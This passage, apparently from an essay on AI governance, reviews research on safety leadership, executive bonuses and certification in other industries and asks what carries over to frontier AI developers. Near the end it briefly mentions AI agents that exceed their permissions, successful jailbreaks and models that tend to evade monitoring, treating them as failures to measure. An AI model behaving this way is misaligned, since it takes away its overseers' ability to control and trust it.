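Many studies link accidents to how committed leaders are to safety. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined earlier studies of safety climate, employees' shared view of how much safety matters at work. Employees' perception of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of safety climate. A later meta-analysis cited by Nguyen (2022) found that employees behaved more safely under leaders who encouraged change.

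Such correlations are weak evidence of whether a poor safety climate leads to injuries or injuries worsen the climate. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt may conclude that managers don't care about safety, even if the managers are no different from those at a luckier site.

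A trial that assigns leaders at random avoids this problem. *Safety leadership* (Mullen and Kelloway, 2009) reports such a trial with 54 leaders from 21 long-term health care organisations. Some leaders received general training in how to inspire and support their staff, some received a version focused on safety, and the rest received none. The researchers then surveyed the leaders and 115 of their employees.

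Training improved leaders' attitudes to safety and their confidence that they could promote it. It also affected employees' ratings of their leaders on safety and of the safety climate. The researchers also measured employees' own safety behaviour and injuries, but didn't report significant effects on either. With about two employees per leader, the trial was probably too small to detect a change in injuries, so it doesn't show that training fails to prevent them.

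Other evaluations have similar limits. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn) studied 520 health care employees in five organisations and found better scores for safety climate and behaviour in the group that took part. *WorkSafeNB S.A.F.E.R Training & Evaluation* (Kelloway and Mullen) found that leaders who had taken a later course reported doing more to promote safety, but people who have just been on a course may overstate how much they have changed.

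Training could still be worthwhile for a frontier developer, because it costs little and managers may not realise what staff infer from their questions. If the head of a product team asks about the launch date at every meeting but never about test results, the staff will notice. But nobody has shown that a course would persuade a chief executive to give up a profitable launch. The leaders in these trials ran care homes and similar services, where safety mainly conflicted with the demands of a busy shift.

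Linking executives' pay to safety gives them a more direct reason to care about it, but the effect depends on what the company measures. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill. Transocean later called 2010 its best year for safety because its overall accident rate had been low, and it awarded executives bonuses partly on that basis. After public criticism, its senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

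An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by paying executives to reduce the number of reported incidents. That number would mostly measure minor failures, and the bonus would give staff a reason not to report them. A better bonus might depend on whether evaluators finished their planned tests and whether leaders answered the evaluators' objections. Executives can influence both measures, and a board can check both without waiting for a disaster.

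Personal certification is meant to make leaders accountable by putting their names on a document. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly signing a false one. The evidence that certification helps is mixed. Hirtle (2006) found that share prices rose slightly at bank companies whose executives certified their accounts, but Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no clear effect among large companies in general. Both studies measured investors' reactions, which can't show whether the accounts became more accurate.

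Having to sign the Challenger recommendation did not stop Kilminster from approving the launch. A signature is more likely to affect behaviour if the signer must first show that they understand the evidence, as Barrett and colleagues propose for AI safety cases, and if a false statement has legal consequences. Even then, the law can punish a lie about a test result more easily than an optimistic judgement about what the result means.

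### Where the comparison with AI fails

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a difference of 12%, but Caskey and Ozel needed tens of thousands of yearly records to detect it. Carpenter had data on more than 300 drugs and still could not settle the argument with the FDA. Each frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and the harms that matter most have not happened, so a similar study of AI could take decades to produce a clear answer.

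Researchers on AI could instead study smaller failures, such as successful jailbreaks or agents that exceed their permissions. These are more common, but each developer decides what to count and publish, whereas American employers have to record injuries according to a common definition. A developer that looks harder for problems will seem to have more of them.

The older industries also have clearer standards. NASA knew that its seals were not supposed to erode and that its fuel tank was not supposed to shed foam, so people could later see exactly when it had started to accept less. Frontier developers often have no such rule for a model's honesty or its tendency to evade monitoring, and they change their tests as models improve, so a standard can more easily slip without anyone noticing.

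In some of these industries, a regulator can also stop the work. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and federal inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous coal mine. The Californian and European laws on frontier AI do not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, although the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw one. A drug company's safety chief can warn colleagues that the FDA will reject a weak application, but a safety chief at an AI developer usually has to persuade the chief executive without being able to give such a warning.
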